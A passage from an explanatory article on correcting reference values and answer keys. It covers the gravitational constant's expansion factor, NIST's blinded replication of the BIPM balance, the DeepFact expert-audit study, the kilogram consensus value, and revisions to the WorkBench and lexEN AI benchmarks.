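A ratio near 1 means that the results scatter about as much as their uncertainties imply. After expansion, χ² for G was 12.9, so *R* was √(12.9/15), or 0.93. Expansion had multiplied every uncertainty by 3.9, so the original ratio was about 0.93 × 3.9, or 3.6.

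Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, recalculated the ratio from the original data and obtained 3.61. If the stated uncertainties were right, the chance of so much scatter would be about 10⁻³³. Leaving out the BIPM's 2014 result lowers the ratio only to 3.07, so one bad experiment cannot account for the conflict. Expanding the uncertainties lowers the ratio to 0.93, but this is not evidence that the results agree, because a large enough expansion factor would reconcile any set of numbers.

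In 2010, CODATA used an expansion factor of 14. The smaller factor used since then doesn't by itself show that agreement has become much better, because the task group followed a different rule in 2010. It wanted the highest and lowest results to lie within about twice the *recommended value's* uncertainty. The BIPM's 2001 result, for instance, was 0.00175 above the 2010 recommendation, or 2.2 times the recommendation's uncertainty of 0.00080. Under that rule, the 2022 data would have needed a factor of about 30, mainly because of one very low result that itself had a large uncertainty. Readers therefore need to know the rule behind an expansion factor to interpret its size.

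By multiplying the uncertainties by 3.9, CODATA admits that at least some laboratories have systematic errors they do not know about. The factor does not identify those laboratories or their errors. CODATA also applied it to results that show no sign of error, such as a measurement from Wuppertal, Germany, that differs from the recommended value by less than a tenth of its original uncertainty.

Kumar compared this treatment with adding a fixed extra uncertainty to every result. Multiplication fitted the sixteen results somewhat better, but that does not show that the laboratories' errors work this way. The type of experiment does not explain the conflict either. *Activities of Working Group 13* (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2025) reports that an international working group on G found no error that depends on the method.

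One proposal is to replace the weighted mean with a kind of weighted median, which gives 6.674486(48). The uncertainty is a third of CODATA's, although the method uses no new measurements. A median is less sensitive to a few extreme results, but it cannot correct an error that many laboratories share.

### Repeating the BIPM experiment at NIST

The BIPM measured G twice, first obtaining 6.67559(27) in 2001. The team then rebuilt and replaced most of the apparatus and obtained 6.67554(16). The two results differ by only 0.00005, but both are far above the recommended value. When the same team repeats a measurement with related equipment, it may repeat its own systematic error. People who solve their own benchmark questions a second time face the same risk.

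In 2016 the BIPM sent the balance to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger and colleagues spent ten years replicating the experiment. According to Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*, the team replaced the disk that carries the inner masses and rewrote the control software, so the replication was not exact.

The balance has four cylinders on a rotating carousel and four smaller ones on a disk inside the carousel. The disk hangs from a copper-beryllium ribbon about as thick as a human hair. When the carousel turns, the outer cylinders pull the inner ones sideways and exert a torque, or twisting force, on the disk. The team measured this torque in two ways.

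In the free mode, the disk turns until the ribbon's resistance balances the pull of gravity. The torque is *κθ*, where *θ* is the angle of the turn and *κ* is the stiffness of the ribbon, which experimenters can work out from how quickly the disk swings back and forth. In the servo mode, electrodes hold the disk still with an electrical torque of

½*V*² × d*C*/d*θ*,

where *V* is the voltage and d*C*/d*θ* is the rate at which the electrodes' capacitance, or ability to store charge, changes with the angle. An error in the voltage would affect only the servo mode, so comparing the modes can expose it. An error in the position of the outer masses would affect both modes, and their agreement would not reveal it.

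The team ran the experiment with copper masses and again with sapphire ones, to test whether the material made a difference.

Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French value. He asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the measured weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. An incorrect mass leads to an incorrect G, so nobody analysing the data could tell how close the result was to the BIPM's.

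Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2022) write in *Determination of the Gravitational Constant Using a BIPM Balance* that the team had planned to announce a result at a conference in December 2022. Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realized that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, and he postponed the announcement. Birge suspected others of no longer looking for faults once they reached the expected answer. Schlamminger could not have done this, because he didn't know how close his result was to that answer or whether the correction would bring it closer.

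He opened the envelope during his talk at a conference on 11 July 2024. The secret number had to be large and negative to match the French result, and it was negative but too large.

Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* reports the published value as 6.67387 ± 0.00038, a relative uncertainty of 57 parts in a million. NIST puts it 0.0235% below the French result. The gap is 0.025% when calculated from the figure CODATA lists for the BIPM's 2014 experiment. This second gap is about four times the uncertainty of the difference if the two experiments' errors are independent.

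The analysis continued for almost two years after the team had seen the answer. The uncertainty presented in 2024 was 24 parts in a million, less than half the final uncertainty. An abstract on NIST's website for *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) still gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020. The final value is 0.00021 higher, which brings it closer to both the French result and the recommended value. The change may be entirely justified, but the envelope could not prevent bias in decisions the team made after opening it.

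The team did find a source of error that nobody had described before. A small temperature difference across the vacuum chamber makes the remaining gas exert a torque on the balance. The BIPM had not allowed for this effect, and too little is known about the temperatures and pressure in its laboratory to correct the old result. Schlamminger told The Debrief, in *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, that the effect probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy.

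### Disagreement within the NIST data

NIST's announcement describes the results for copper and sapphire as virtually identical. The values that Kumar takes from the published paper show a larger difference, at least in the servo mode:

| Masses | Mode | G, 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² | Relative uncertainty, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Servo | 6.673642 | 23 |
| Copper | Free | 6.674021 | 30 |
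| Sapphire | Servo | 6.672637 | 38 |
| Sapphire | Free | 6.673636 | 94 |

The values from copper and sapphire agree within their uncertainties in the free mode, but differ by about 150 parts in a million in the servo mode. That difference is more than three times its uncertainty if the two errors are independent. Kumar calculated a Birge ratio of 2.89 for the four values, allowing for their correlations. One balance in one laboratory therefore produced nearly as much unexplained disagreement, relative to its stated uncertainties, as all the laboratories together.

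The free mode also gave a higher value than the servo mode with both materials. Kumar used four pairs of torque measurements to test two simple explanations. The first was that one mode is wrong by a fixed percentage, as if an instrument had the wrong scale. The second was that one mode is wrong by a fixed torque, like a kitchen scale that always reads 5 grams too high.

The fixed torque fitted much better than the fixed percentage, with a χ² of 1.1 against 12.1, where about 3 would be normal. The best estimate of the torque was 1.9 piconewton metres, or 61 parts in a million of the torque on the copper masses. Sapphire is less than half as dense and produces a weaker pull, so the same offset amounts to 137 parts in a million. These two figures match the pattern in the table fairly well.

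Kumar's analysis treats the four pairs as independent although they share an apparatus, and it cannot show which mode is wrong. The torque from the remaining gas is about 1.4 piconewton metres, similar in size to the offset, but no evidence links the two. Kumar suggests moving the outer masses to vary the gravitational torque. As the torque grew, a fixed offset would become a smaller fraction of it, while a percentage error would stay the same fraction.

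Blinding could not have removed such an offset, just as it could not have corrected Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. Comparing modes and materials exposed the problem.

The NIST team responded by adding what it calls "dark uncertainty", an allowance for the unexplained scatter among its own results. This allowance is the main reason its published uncertainty is larger than the BIPM's, and the team presents the larger figure as a more complete account rather than a sign of a worse measurement. CODATA's expansion factor serves a similar purpose for the results from the sixteen laboratories.

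Kumar's comparison with older experiments depends heavily on such an allowance. If the stated uncertainties are right, the chance of the four NIST values disagreeing so much with the older results, excluding the BIPM's 2014 measurement, is about 1 in 80 million. If both sets of uncertainties are about three times too small, the disagreement is unremarkable. If only the older ones are too small, the chance is still about 1 in 4 million.

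### Effect on the recommended value

The published NIST value is 0.00043 below the 2022 recommended value. The uncertainty of that difference is √(0.00038² + 0.00015²), or 0.00041, so the two agree. The replication casts much more doubt on the BIPM's result than on the recommended value.

For the 2022 adjustment, the task group considered work available by 31 December of that year. If it keeps to its four-year schedule, the deadline for the next adjustment will be the end of 2026, so the NIST paper appeared in time to be considered. The group will still have to decide whether to include the result and how to treat its connection with the BIPM result.

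If NIST's result were simply added to the other sixteen, its uncertainty of 0.00038 would give it just under 1% of the weight, and it would lower the mean by about 0.000004. The BIPM's 2014 result would keep nearly 6%, because its stated uncertainty is 0.00016. NIST looked harder for errors in essentially the same balance, yet its result would have about a sixth of the influence of the BIPM's. A weighted mean gives more weight to results with smaller stated uncertainties, whether or not those uncertainties are justified, and multiplying every uncertainty by the same expansion factor does not change the relative weights.

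The expansion factor would also stay at 3.9, because the BIPM's residual would hardly change. If the task group instead dropped the BIPM's 2014 result, the mean would fall by about 0.00007, half its present uncertainty. JILA's low result would then have the largest residual, −6.5, and the factor would still have to be about 3.3.

People can still use the recommended value. Terry Quinn, who led the BIPM measurement, told Scientific American that it is good enough for most purposes at the moment. Engineers calculate a satellite's orbit from the product of G and the Earth's mass, which is known much better than G itself. Calculating the Earth's mass in kilograms does require G, and the published uncertainty in G limits the precision of the result to about 22 parts in a million.

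## Controlled tests of human experts as the source of truth

A human expert usually settles disputes over an AI answer key by deciding whether the key or the model is right. Researchers can measure how often experts judge correctly by giving them known-answer items, which are hidden test questions whose answers the researchers have already established.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on claims from "deep research reports", the long surveys that AI systems write after searching the web. The experts were doctoral students who had published as first authors in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, AI systems answered them with reports, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students then checked about 40 claims per report against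 the published literature, knowing that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test. The researchers already knew the answers for about a quarter of the claims, and the students judged only 60.8% of these correctly.

### Making and checking the hidden items

The researchers made most of the hidden items by planting an error in a real sentence from the reports. One report put the number of antibiotic resistance genes in soil at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the researchers changed this to one per 300. In another sentence they swapped two papers, crediting each with the other's finding. The planted errors imitated mistakes they had found in real AI reports. This method takes little work, since the researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence false.

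The true items were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, with an explicit citation. A language model checked that the cited source supported each claim, and then a person checked again.

The test set contains 143 hidden items, of which 120 are false. The students scored 60.8%, which means they judged 87 items correctly. Someone who rejected every item without reading it would have scored 84%. Only 23 items are true, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were false items that they accepted.

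The students were probably more accurate on ordinary claims, because far fewer of those were false. According to the final key, only 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported. Suppose the students recognised all 23 true hidden items and therefore caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. At the same rates, their accuracy on ordinary claims would be

0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 53% ≈ 87%.

It would be lower if they also rejected some true claims. The 60.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels in an expert-made key are right. It does show that specialists often miss a planted error in their own field, although the sample was small. The test set covers 15 reports, which, at three reports per student, implies only five students.

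The answers to the hidden items are designated ground truth too. About a month after the last round of checking, the researchers showed the students the hidden items, explained how they had made them, and asked whether the answers were right. The students agreed with all but one of the answers (99.3%), but they already knew the intended answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check. The answers to the true items are also less secure than those to the false items. The benchmark defines a claim as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts it, but the researchers describe checking only the cited source. For the false items, they only had to confirm one deliberate mistake, which is easier than ruling out every possible mistake.

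### The audit-then-score procedure

Huang and colleagues propose treating the experts' labels as the first version of an answer key that others can revise, in a procedure they call audit-then-score. A model, the challenger, gives a verdict and a rationale for every claim. Where its verdict differs from the key, it must submit its evidence. An auditor, who may be an expert or another AI system, compares that evidence with the rationale recorded in the key and accepts the change if the challenger's case is stronger. The challenger gets a score only after the accepted changes have produced a new version of the key.

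Suppose a challenger disagrees with the key on 20 of 100 claims and the auditor accepts 8 of the challenger's proposals. The challenger's score rises from 80% on the old key to 88% on the new one. As in other audits that cover only disputed answers, the score can't fall.

One claim in the benchmark comes from an AI report, which stated that the developers of DeepResearcher, an AI research agent, had tested it on "multi-hop" question sets, including Natural Questions, with a language model as the judge. Multi-hop questions require facts from several documents. The key marks the claim as contradicted because a single fact can answer most of the questions in Natural Questions. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own AI fact-checker, marked it as supported because the DeepResearcher paper does use those question sets and a model as the judge.

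Since the verdicts differ, the procedure sends this claim to an auditor. Everything in DeepFact-Eval's rationale is true, but the rationale doesn't address the word "multi-hop", and under the benchmark's rules one false part makes the whole sentence false. The auditor should therefore keep the label, and DeepFact-Eval loses the point. If DeepFact-Eval had produced good evidence that Natural Questions requires several documents, the auditor should have changed the label to "supported", recorded the new rationale and given DeepFact-Eval the point.

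The students labelled the claims alone in the first of four rounds and audited an AI system's verdicts in the other three. The table shows their accuracy on the hidden items and the work each round required on the test set.

| Round | Task | Accuracy on hidden items | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Label claims alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | Audit SmolAgents, running on GPT-4.1 | about 80% | 361 | 21.1% |
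| 2 | Audit DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Audit DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The finished benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims from 20 reports. The students' 621 claims form the test set, and the team labelled another 323 claims, from computer science reports, for development. The project took more than 400 hours of expert work. The three audits together took about half as long as the initial labelling, because each round left fewer disputes.

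### Explanations for the improvement

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better at auditing than labelling. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team's account for a wider audience, suggests a reason. A labeller has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two finished cases. This explanation is plausible, but the students may also have improved through practice, by deferring to the AI, or by becoming more suspicious of every claim.

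The experiment had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without AI help. The students returned to the same claims in every round, which the researchers say encouraged careful reconsideration. Practice can also improve accuracy considerably. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The accuracy of workers who had no AI help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between an early and a late wave of the experiments.

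The way the students' verdicts changed gives some evidence about what helped them. Huang and colleagues report these changes as percentages of the hidden items. Converted to counts, they match the first audit:

| Student's verdict before the audit | AI's verdict | Items | Student right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
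| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students corrected none of the 16 items on which the AI was also wrong. If a second look had been enough, they should have corrected some, which suggests that the AI's evidence led to their other corrections. But those 16 items may have been the hardest, and an AI that agrees with a mistake gives false reassurance.

The students did more than defer to the AI. If they had accepted all its verdicts, they would have got 104 of the 143 items right, or 73%. After the audit they had 115 right, more than they or the AI had got alone.

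Growing suspicion is harder to rule out. Because 84% of the hidden items were false, a student who became readier to reject any claim would have scored better without judging better. Rejecting every claim would have scored higher than the students did after the first audit. Suspicion alone can't explain the final 90.9%, since 130 correct answers must include at least 10 of the 23 true items. Separate scores for the true and false items would show how much it contributed.

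### Whether reviewers correct an AI or follow it

In the first audit, the students abandoned a correct verdict in 4 of the 23 cases (17%) where the AI contradicted it. Reviewers in other experiments have followed wrong advice more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%.

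Teaching people about AI's mistakes does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the harm was confined to the three cases with planted errors, accuracy on those was about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

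An auditor sees the AI's rationale as well as its verdict, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this helps. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of showing workers the output of an AI fact-checker, on 280 sentences where its confidence was low. Workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly.

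Workers who saw only search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, scored 79.3% where the AI was right and 64.0% where it was wrong. The second score was about the same as that of unaided workers, so the evidence helped them without misleading them. Another group saw two AI rationales for opposite verdicts and did no better or worse than unaided workers. In the late wave, when the workers had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and the fullest version of the output made them less accurate overall.

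*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for rationales. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, most of them with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 30.4% of the time, about as often as colleagues who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and followed the top one at least 63% of the time when it was wrong.

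Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned this way and 75% when it gave a short answer. When the researchers kept only cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage. The 30.4% also comes from just four cases. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model helped people check AI answers faster, but people who saw them were worse at spotting the AI's errors.

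A reviewer's knowledge and workload also affect which errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Some workers had to correct each figure they rejected. They rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

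DeepFact's students had a similar extra task from the second audit onwards, when they had to write their own rationale for every label they changed. The rationales are a useful record, and having to write them may discourage careless changes, but Beck and colleagues' result suggests that this requirement also makes auditors more likely to leave a wrong label unchanged.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that online workers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards a language model's suggestions, but left open whether specialists would be influenced less. DeepFact's students were rarely misled, which is encouraging, but they had recorded their own verdicts before seeing the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to record their own answer first reduced over-reliance, so this order may have protected the students as much as their expertise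 did.

### When a disagreement should trigger a review

Before the first audit, the students and the AI disagreed on 63 hidden items, and the students were wrong on 40 of them, so reviewing those disputes was clearly worthwhile. The students and the AI were both wrong on 16 items, close to the 15 or so expected by chance if their errors were unrelated. Real errors may overlap more than planted ones, because an AI fact-checker can share a misconception with the AI that wrote the report.

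Huang and colleagues plan to begin an audit only when a challenger beats the current key on the hidden items. This avoids expensive audits, but it is too strict where a wrong label would do much harm. Suppose the key is right on 91% of claims and a challenger on 83%, with unrelated errors and only two possible verdicts. The key would be wrong in about a third of their disputes, and the challenger would contradict 83% of the key's errors. Evidence is a better trigger than the challenger's overall score. If a challenger produces a relevant source missing from the recorded rationale, an auditor should look at it even if the challenger is usually less accurate than the key.

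Maintainers with a small budget can leave some disputes unresolved. In a simulation based on DeepFact's records, auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round raised the final accuracy to 89.5%, nearly as high as the 90.9% from auditing all of them. Auditing a quarter raised it to only 76.2%.

Maintainers could also estimate how many errors the key and the challenger share by having experts check a random sample of the claims on which the two agree.

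### Keeping the challenger from rewriting the key

The challenger gains a point from every change that the auditor accepts, so the procedure needs protection against persuasive but wrong arguments. Recorded rationales provide some, because the challenger has to rebut a specific argument. The hidden items provide more, because their answers stay fixed while the labels change, so falling accuracy on them would show that auditors were accepting bad changes. Like the NIST team's sealed envelope, the hidden items also keep people from steering towards an answer they already know.

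Requiring a second auditor is less clearly useful. Huang and colleagues simulated a rule that a human and an AI auditor must both accept a change, and it blocked good changes as well as bad ones. With this rule, accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second audit but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

The team acknowledges that repeated updates could fit the answer key to how the challenger and auditors reason and search. It plans to let AI auditors handle most future updates, with a fresh expert audit once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts, or 31 changes for the 621 test claims.

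This limit is too loose for comparing systems with similar scores. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, a difference of about 24 claims. Changing twelve labels could erase that difference if each change made the GPT-5 version's answer wrong and the GPT-4.1 version's answer right.

DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage over its rivals because it was the challenger in two of the three audits, so its arguments helped shape the answer key. GPT-Researcher, the best rival at 69.1%, never had a chance to challenge a label. No rival had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden items, so the team scored every rival on a fixed version. The 14-point gap is probably too large for this advantage to explain, but a fairer comparison would collect challenges from every system before scoring any of them.

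Auditors should also not know which side wrote which rationale. The team tried this on 17 disputes between DeepFact-Eval and the original labels in SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims. Experts who compared the rationales without knowing their source preferred DeepFact-Eval's in 4 disputes, preferred the original in 6 and could not decide in 7.

Another 12 SciFact disputes were left out of that comparison because the benchmark's evidence did not support its label. One label endorsed the claim that the gene CHEK2 has no association with breast cancer, although the cited study's finding of no convincing link covered only the gene's common variants. DeepFact-Eval was right to reject that claim. But the team counted all 12 disputes in DeepFact-Eval's favour when it estimated the system's true accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. A label with poor evidence can still be correct,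 so an auditor should check the challenger's evidence before ruling in its favour.

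## Two revision procedures in use: the kilogram and AI benchmarks

Researchers have so far used the audit-then-score procedure to revise one research benchmark. Since 2021, metrologists have issued three values for passing on the kilogram, under rules they wrote in advance. National laboratories around the world apply these values. In 2026, two teams also published detailed accounts of how they had corrected existing AI benchmarks.

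### Why laboratories share a consensus value

Since the 2019 redefinition, any national laboratory with a Kibble balance or a suitable silicon sphere can in principle realize the kilogram by itself. In practice, the experiments did not agree well enough for this. *Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) reports that the eight results used to fix the value of the Planck constant, *h*, differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. CODATA had enlarged the uncertainties by a factor of 1.7, but *Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2020* (Stock and Davidson, 2020) had pointed out that this left the experiments themselves in conflict.

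Laboratories' kilograms would have differed by up to 70 µg if each laboratory had relied on its own experiment, according to *Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022). Some commercial calibration laboratories could detect a difference that large.

The CCM therefore asked laboratories to base their calibrations on a shared average, the consensus value. The CCM's *detailed note on the dissemination process after the redefinition of the kilogram* (2019) gives the rules. Every three years (originally every two), laboratories with realization experiments determine the masses of one or two of their own kilogram standards and send the standards to the BIPM. BIPM staff compare them with one another and with the BIPM's own standards. In the latest round, they measured 468 differences in mass and calculated the set of masses that fitted those differences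 best. The result of each comparison is a weighted mean of the laboratories' results. The consensus value is the simple average of the results of the last three comparisons, which smooths out jumps.

Every result in these calculations is relative to the old kilogram, which the BIPM preserves in platinum-iridium cylinders that it calibrated against the international prototype in 2014. A result of −10 µg means that the mass of a kilogram standard is 10 µg lower when measured by the experiments than when measured against the BIPM's cylinders.

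The committee chose the consensus value's standard uncertainty of 20 µg rather than calculating it. The statistical uncertainty of the 2026 average is only 4.7 µg. CCM explains that the consensus value represents a typical good experiment and is meant to handle inconsistent results, not to reduce the uncertainty. The larger figure is wiser because physicists have often understated their uncertainties.

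### The revision of 2026

The table shows how the three consensus values came about, in micrograms relative to the baseline.

| In force from | Results in the average | Average | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2021 | 0.0 (prototype, 2014), +12.4 (2016), −18.8 (2019) | −2.1 | 1 kg − 2 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | +12.4 (2016), −18.8 (2019), −15.2 (2021) | −7.2 | 1 kg − 7 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | −18.8 (2019), −15.2 (2021), −10.7 (2024) | −14.9 | 1 kg − 12 µg |

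The published value is the old prototype's current mass, expressed as a difference from 1 kg. In 2026 the average was −14.9 µg, which would have lowered the published value of −7 µg by 7.9 µg. Under the rules, a task group reviews each change and, if necessary, limits it to 5 parts in 10⁹, which is 5 µg on a kilogram. The group applied the limit, so the value moved from −7 to −12 µg.

Most of the shift came from an old result leaving the average. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2023* (2023) lists the earlier inputs, which makes this easy to check. Replacing +12.4 with −10.7 changes an average of three by

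(−10.7 − 12.4)/3 = −7.7 µg.

The remaining 0.2 µg is due to rounding. If the task group had added the 2024 result and kept the 2016 one, the average of all four would have been −8.1 µg, a change of only 0.9 µg. Dropping the 2016 result alone would have lowered the average to −17.0 µg, and adding the new result raised it to −14.9 µg. Over the three latest comparisons, the results have moved towards the old kilogram, even though the official value has moved away from it.

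The 2016 result came from a trial comparison of five experiments. By 2019, the German result had fallen by 46 µg relative to the baseline, after PTB adopted a new silicon crystal, a new value for its atomic spacing and a new way of measuring its surface layers. The American result had fallen by 60 µg, and Stock and Davidson wrote in 2020 that nobody knew why. They also warned that the small first consensus value hid a drop of 31 µg between the two comparisons.

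PTB has since found an error that also affected its 2019 and 2021 results. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) report in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* that the program that analysed X-ray measurements of the silicon spheres had underestimated the oxygen on their surfaces. Correcting this added about 15 µg to the mass of each sphere. But the 2026 calculation used the 2019 and 2021 results as originally published.

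PTB's result had about 34% of the weight in the 2019 comparison and 27% in 2021. If its error was 15 µg both times, correcting it would raise those comparisons to about −13.7 and −11.1 µg, and the average of the three comparisons would be −11.8 µg, almost exactly the published −12 µg. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the cap limits any large change, whether or not the change is correct. Still, a full move to −15 µg would have passed an old mistake on to every laboratory. If the next comparison gives −10.7 µg again, the average will be −12.2 µg and the value can stay at −12 µg.

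### Twelve cylinders in three ranks

Averaging comparisons made years apart only makes sense if the baseline stays the same between them. The BIPM now divides 12 working standards into three ranks by how often staff use them, to guard against the kind of shared wear it discovered in 2014.

Six of the twelve cylinders are for everyday use, and staff calibrate other institutes' standards against them throughout the year. Staff use three more once a year to check those six. They use the last three once every five years, most recently in 2019 and 2024, and clean and wash them first to restore the mass they had in 2014. If handling wears down the everyday cylinders, the yearly check against less used ones will show it.

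Dirt from the air is harder to detect because it settles on standards whether or not anyone uses them. Until 2019 the BIPM could only allow for it by increasing the uncertainty each year. The first check against the washed cylinders then showed that the others had gained about 9 µg, with an uncertainty of about 4 µg. The BIPM decided to add 1.8 µg a year to the masses it assigns to the three middle-rank cylinders.

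The cylinders' masses therefore don't have to stay constant, as long as staff detect and correct for any change. The baseline has to be stable, but it doesn't have to be accurate. If it were 50 µg off, every laboratory's result would shift by the same amount and the differences between them would stay the same. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty of the baseline's stability from 2019 to 2025 at 5 µg. A slow change that affected even the washed cylinders could still go unnoticed.

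### Instructions to users and the end of the scheme

BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram* told users to subtract 5 µg from masses traceable to the 2023 value and 12 µg from masses traceable to the old definition, starting on 1 March 2026. The report with the calculation is dated 7 January, so laboratories had less than two months' notice. They did not have to change their stated uncertainties again. That had been the larger task in 2021, when 31 national institutes revised theirs, according to BIPM's *Dissemination from the Consensus Value for the kilogram* (2023).

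In 2023 the CCM recommended that certificates state the consensus value they are based on. Without that information, a laboratory could mistake a revision for a change in one of its weights. Suppose a weight measured 1 kg + 100 µg in 2022 and 1 kg + 92 µg in the summer of 2026. The measured value fell by 8 µg, but the official scale moved by −10 µg between those dates, from −2 µg to −12 µg, so the weight gained 2 µg. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) recommends removing the adjustments in this way before looking for drift.

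The scheme is temporary. It can end when at least five experiments agree with the result of a comparison, have given consistent results in two consecutive comparisons, and have relative uncertainties of no more than 40 parts in 10⁹. At least three of them need uncertainties of 20 parts in 10⁹ or less, and the group must include both the electrical method and the silicon spheres. The consensus value must also be within 5 parts in 10⁹ of the latest comparison.

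The 2024 comparison came close to meeting these conditions. Its ten results passed the overall test of consistency, with a χ² of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9. The difference between the Canadian and German results fell from 50 µg in 2021 to 28 µg. Only the American, Canadian and German experiments had uncertainties below 20 µg. But the Canadian result was 20.2 µg above the weighted mean, just over twice the uncertainty of that difference, so on a strict reading only two of the three qualified.

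### Two corrected benchmarks

WorkBench tests whether AI agents can do office work, such as scheduling meetings and sending emails, in a simulated workplace. A program marks each of the 690 tasks by comparing the calendar, inbox and other databases with the state the answer key requires. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrects the benchmark, which Styles and Miller had released with colleagues in 2024.

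Some errors came from bugs in the programs that generated the answer key. For tasks about the "last N days", the programs counted one day too many. In other tasks, the instructions always read "more than", although the answer was sometimes based on "less than". One task required the agent to delay a meeting by two hours, but no meeting could end after 6 pm. The delayed meeting would have ended at 6:30, so an agent that correctly refused was marked wrong.

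Styles and Miller changed the wording or the required result of 56 tasks (8%). The whole revision, including fixes to the data and the grading, affected about 14% of the tasks. To measure the effect of the corrections, they ran GPT-4 on both versions under the same conditions. It completed 49% of the tasks on the old version and 57% on the new one.

About a quarter of the apparent progress since GPT-4 came from changes to the test and to how the researchers ran it. GPT-4's published score in 2024 was 43%. Rerunning it added 6 points before the tasks were corrected, probably because newer software handles an agent's commands more reliably. The best model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks, which is 55 points above GPT-4's published score but 41 above its score on the corrected tasks.

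The other benchmark, lexEN, tests whether a model can identify which of several dictionary senses a word has in a given sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) built it from 4,917 items that another team had already corrected once. They had eight variants of GPT-5.5 answer every item. On 363 items, the answers of at least six variants differed from the label, and these items went to three professional lexicographers for review.

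The lexicographers worked independently and did not see the old label or the sense each model had chosen. The team had set the decision rule in advance. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label. If at least two found the item unanswerable, or all three chose different senses, the team removed it. The team changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items.

One of the changed labels was for the word "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The old label was for the sense "an investigation". All three lexicographers took the word to mean a written document, because the next sentence refers to "the report".

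The procedure makes each change easy to defend but leaves most of the answer key unexamined. No lexicographer looked at the other 4,554 items, including 504 where at least one GPT-5.5 variant disagreed with the label. Labels could change only where the GPT-5.5 variants had disagreed with them, which favours language models as a group, as Philippov and colleagues acknowledge. The review screen also highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or the models had found plausible, which may have influenced the lexicographers despite a warning not to treat the highlights as hints.

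### Repairs that add new flaws

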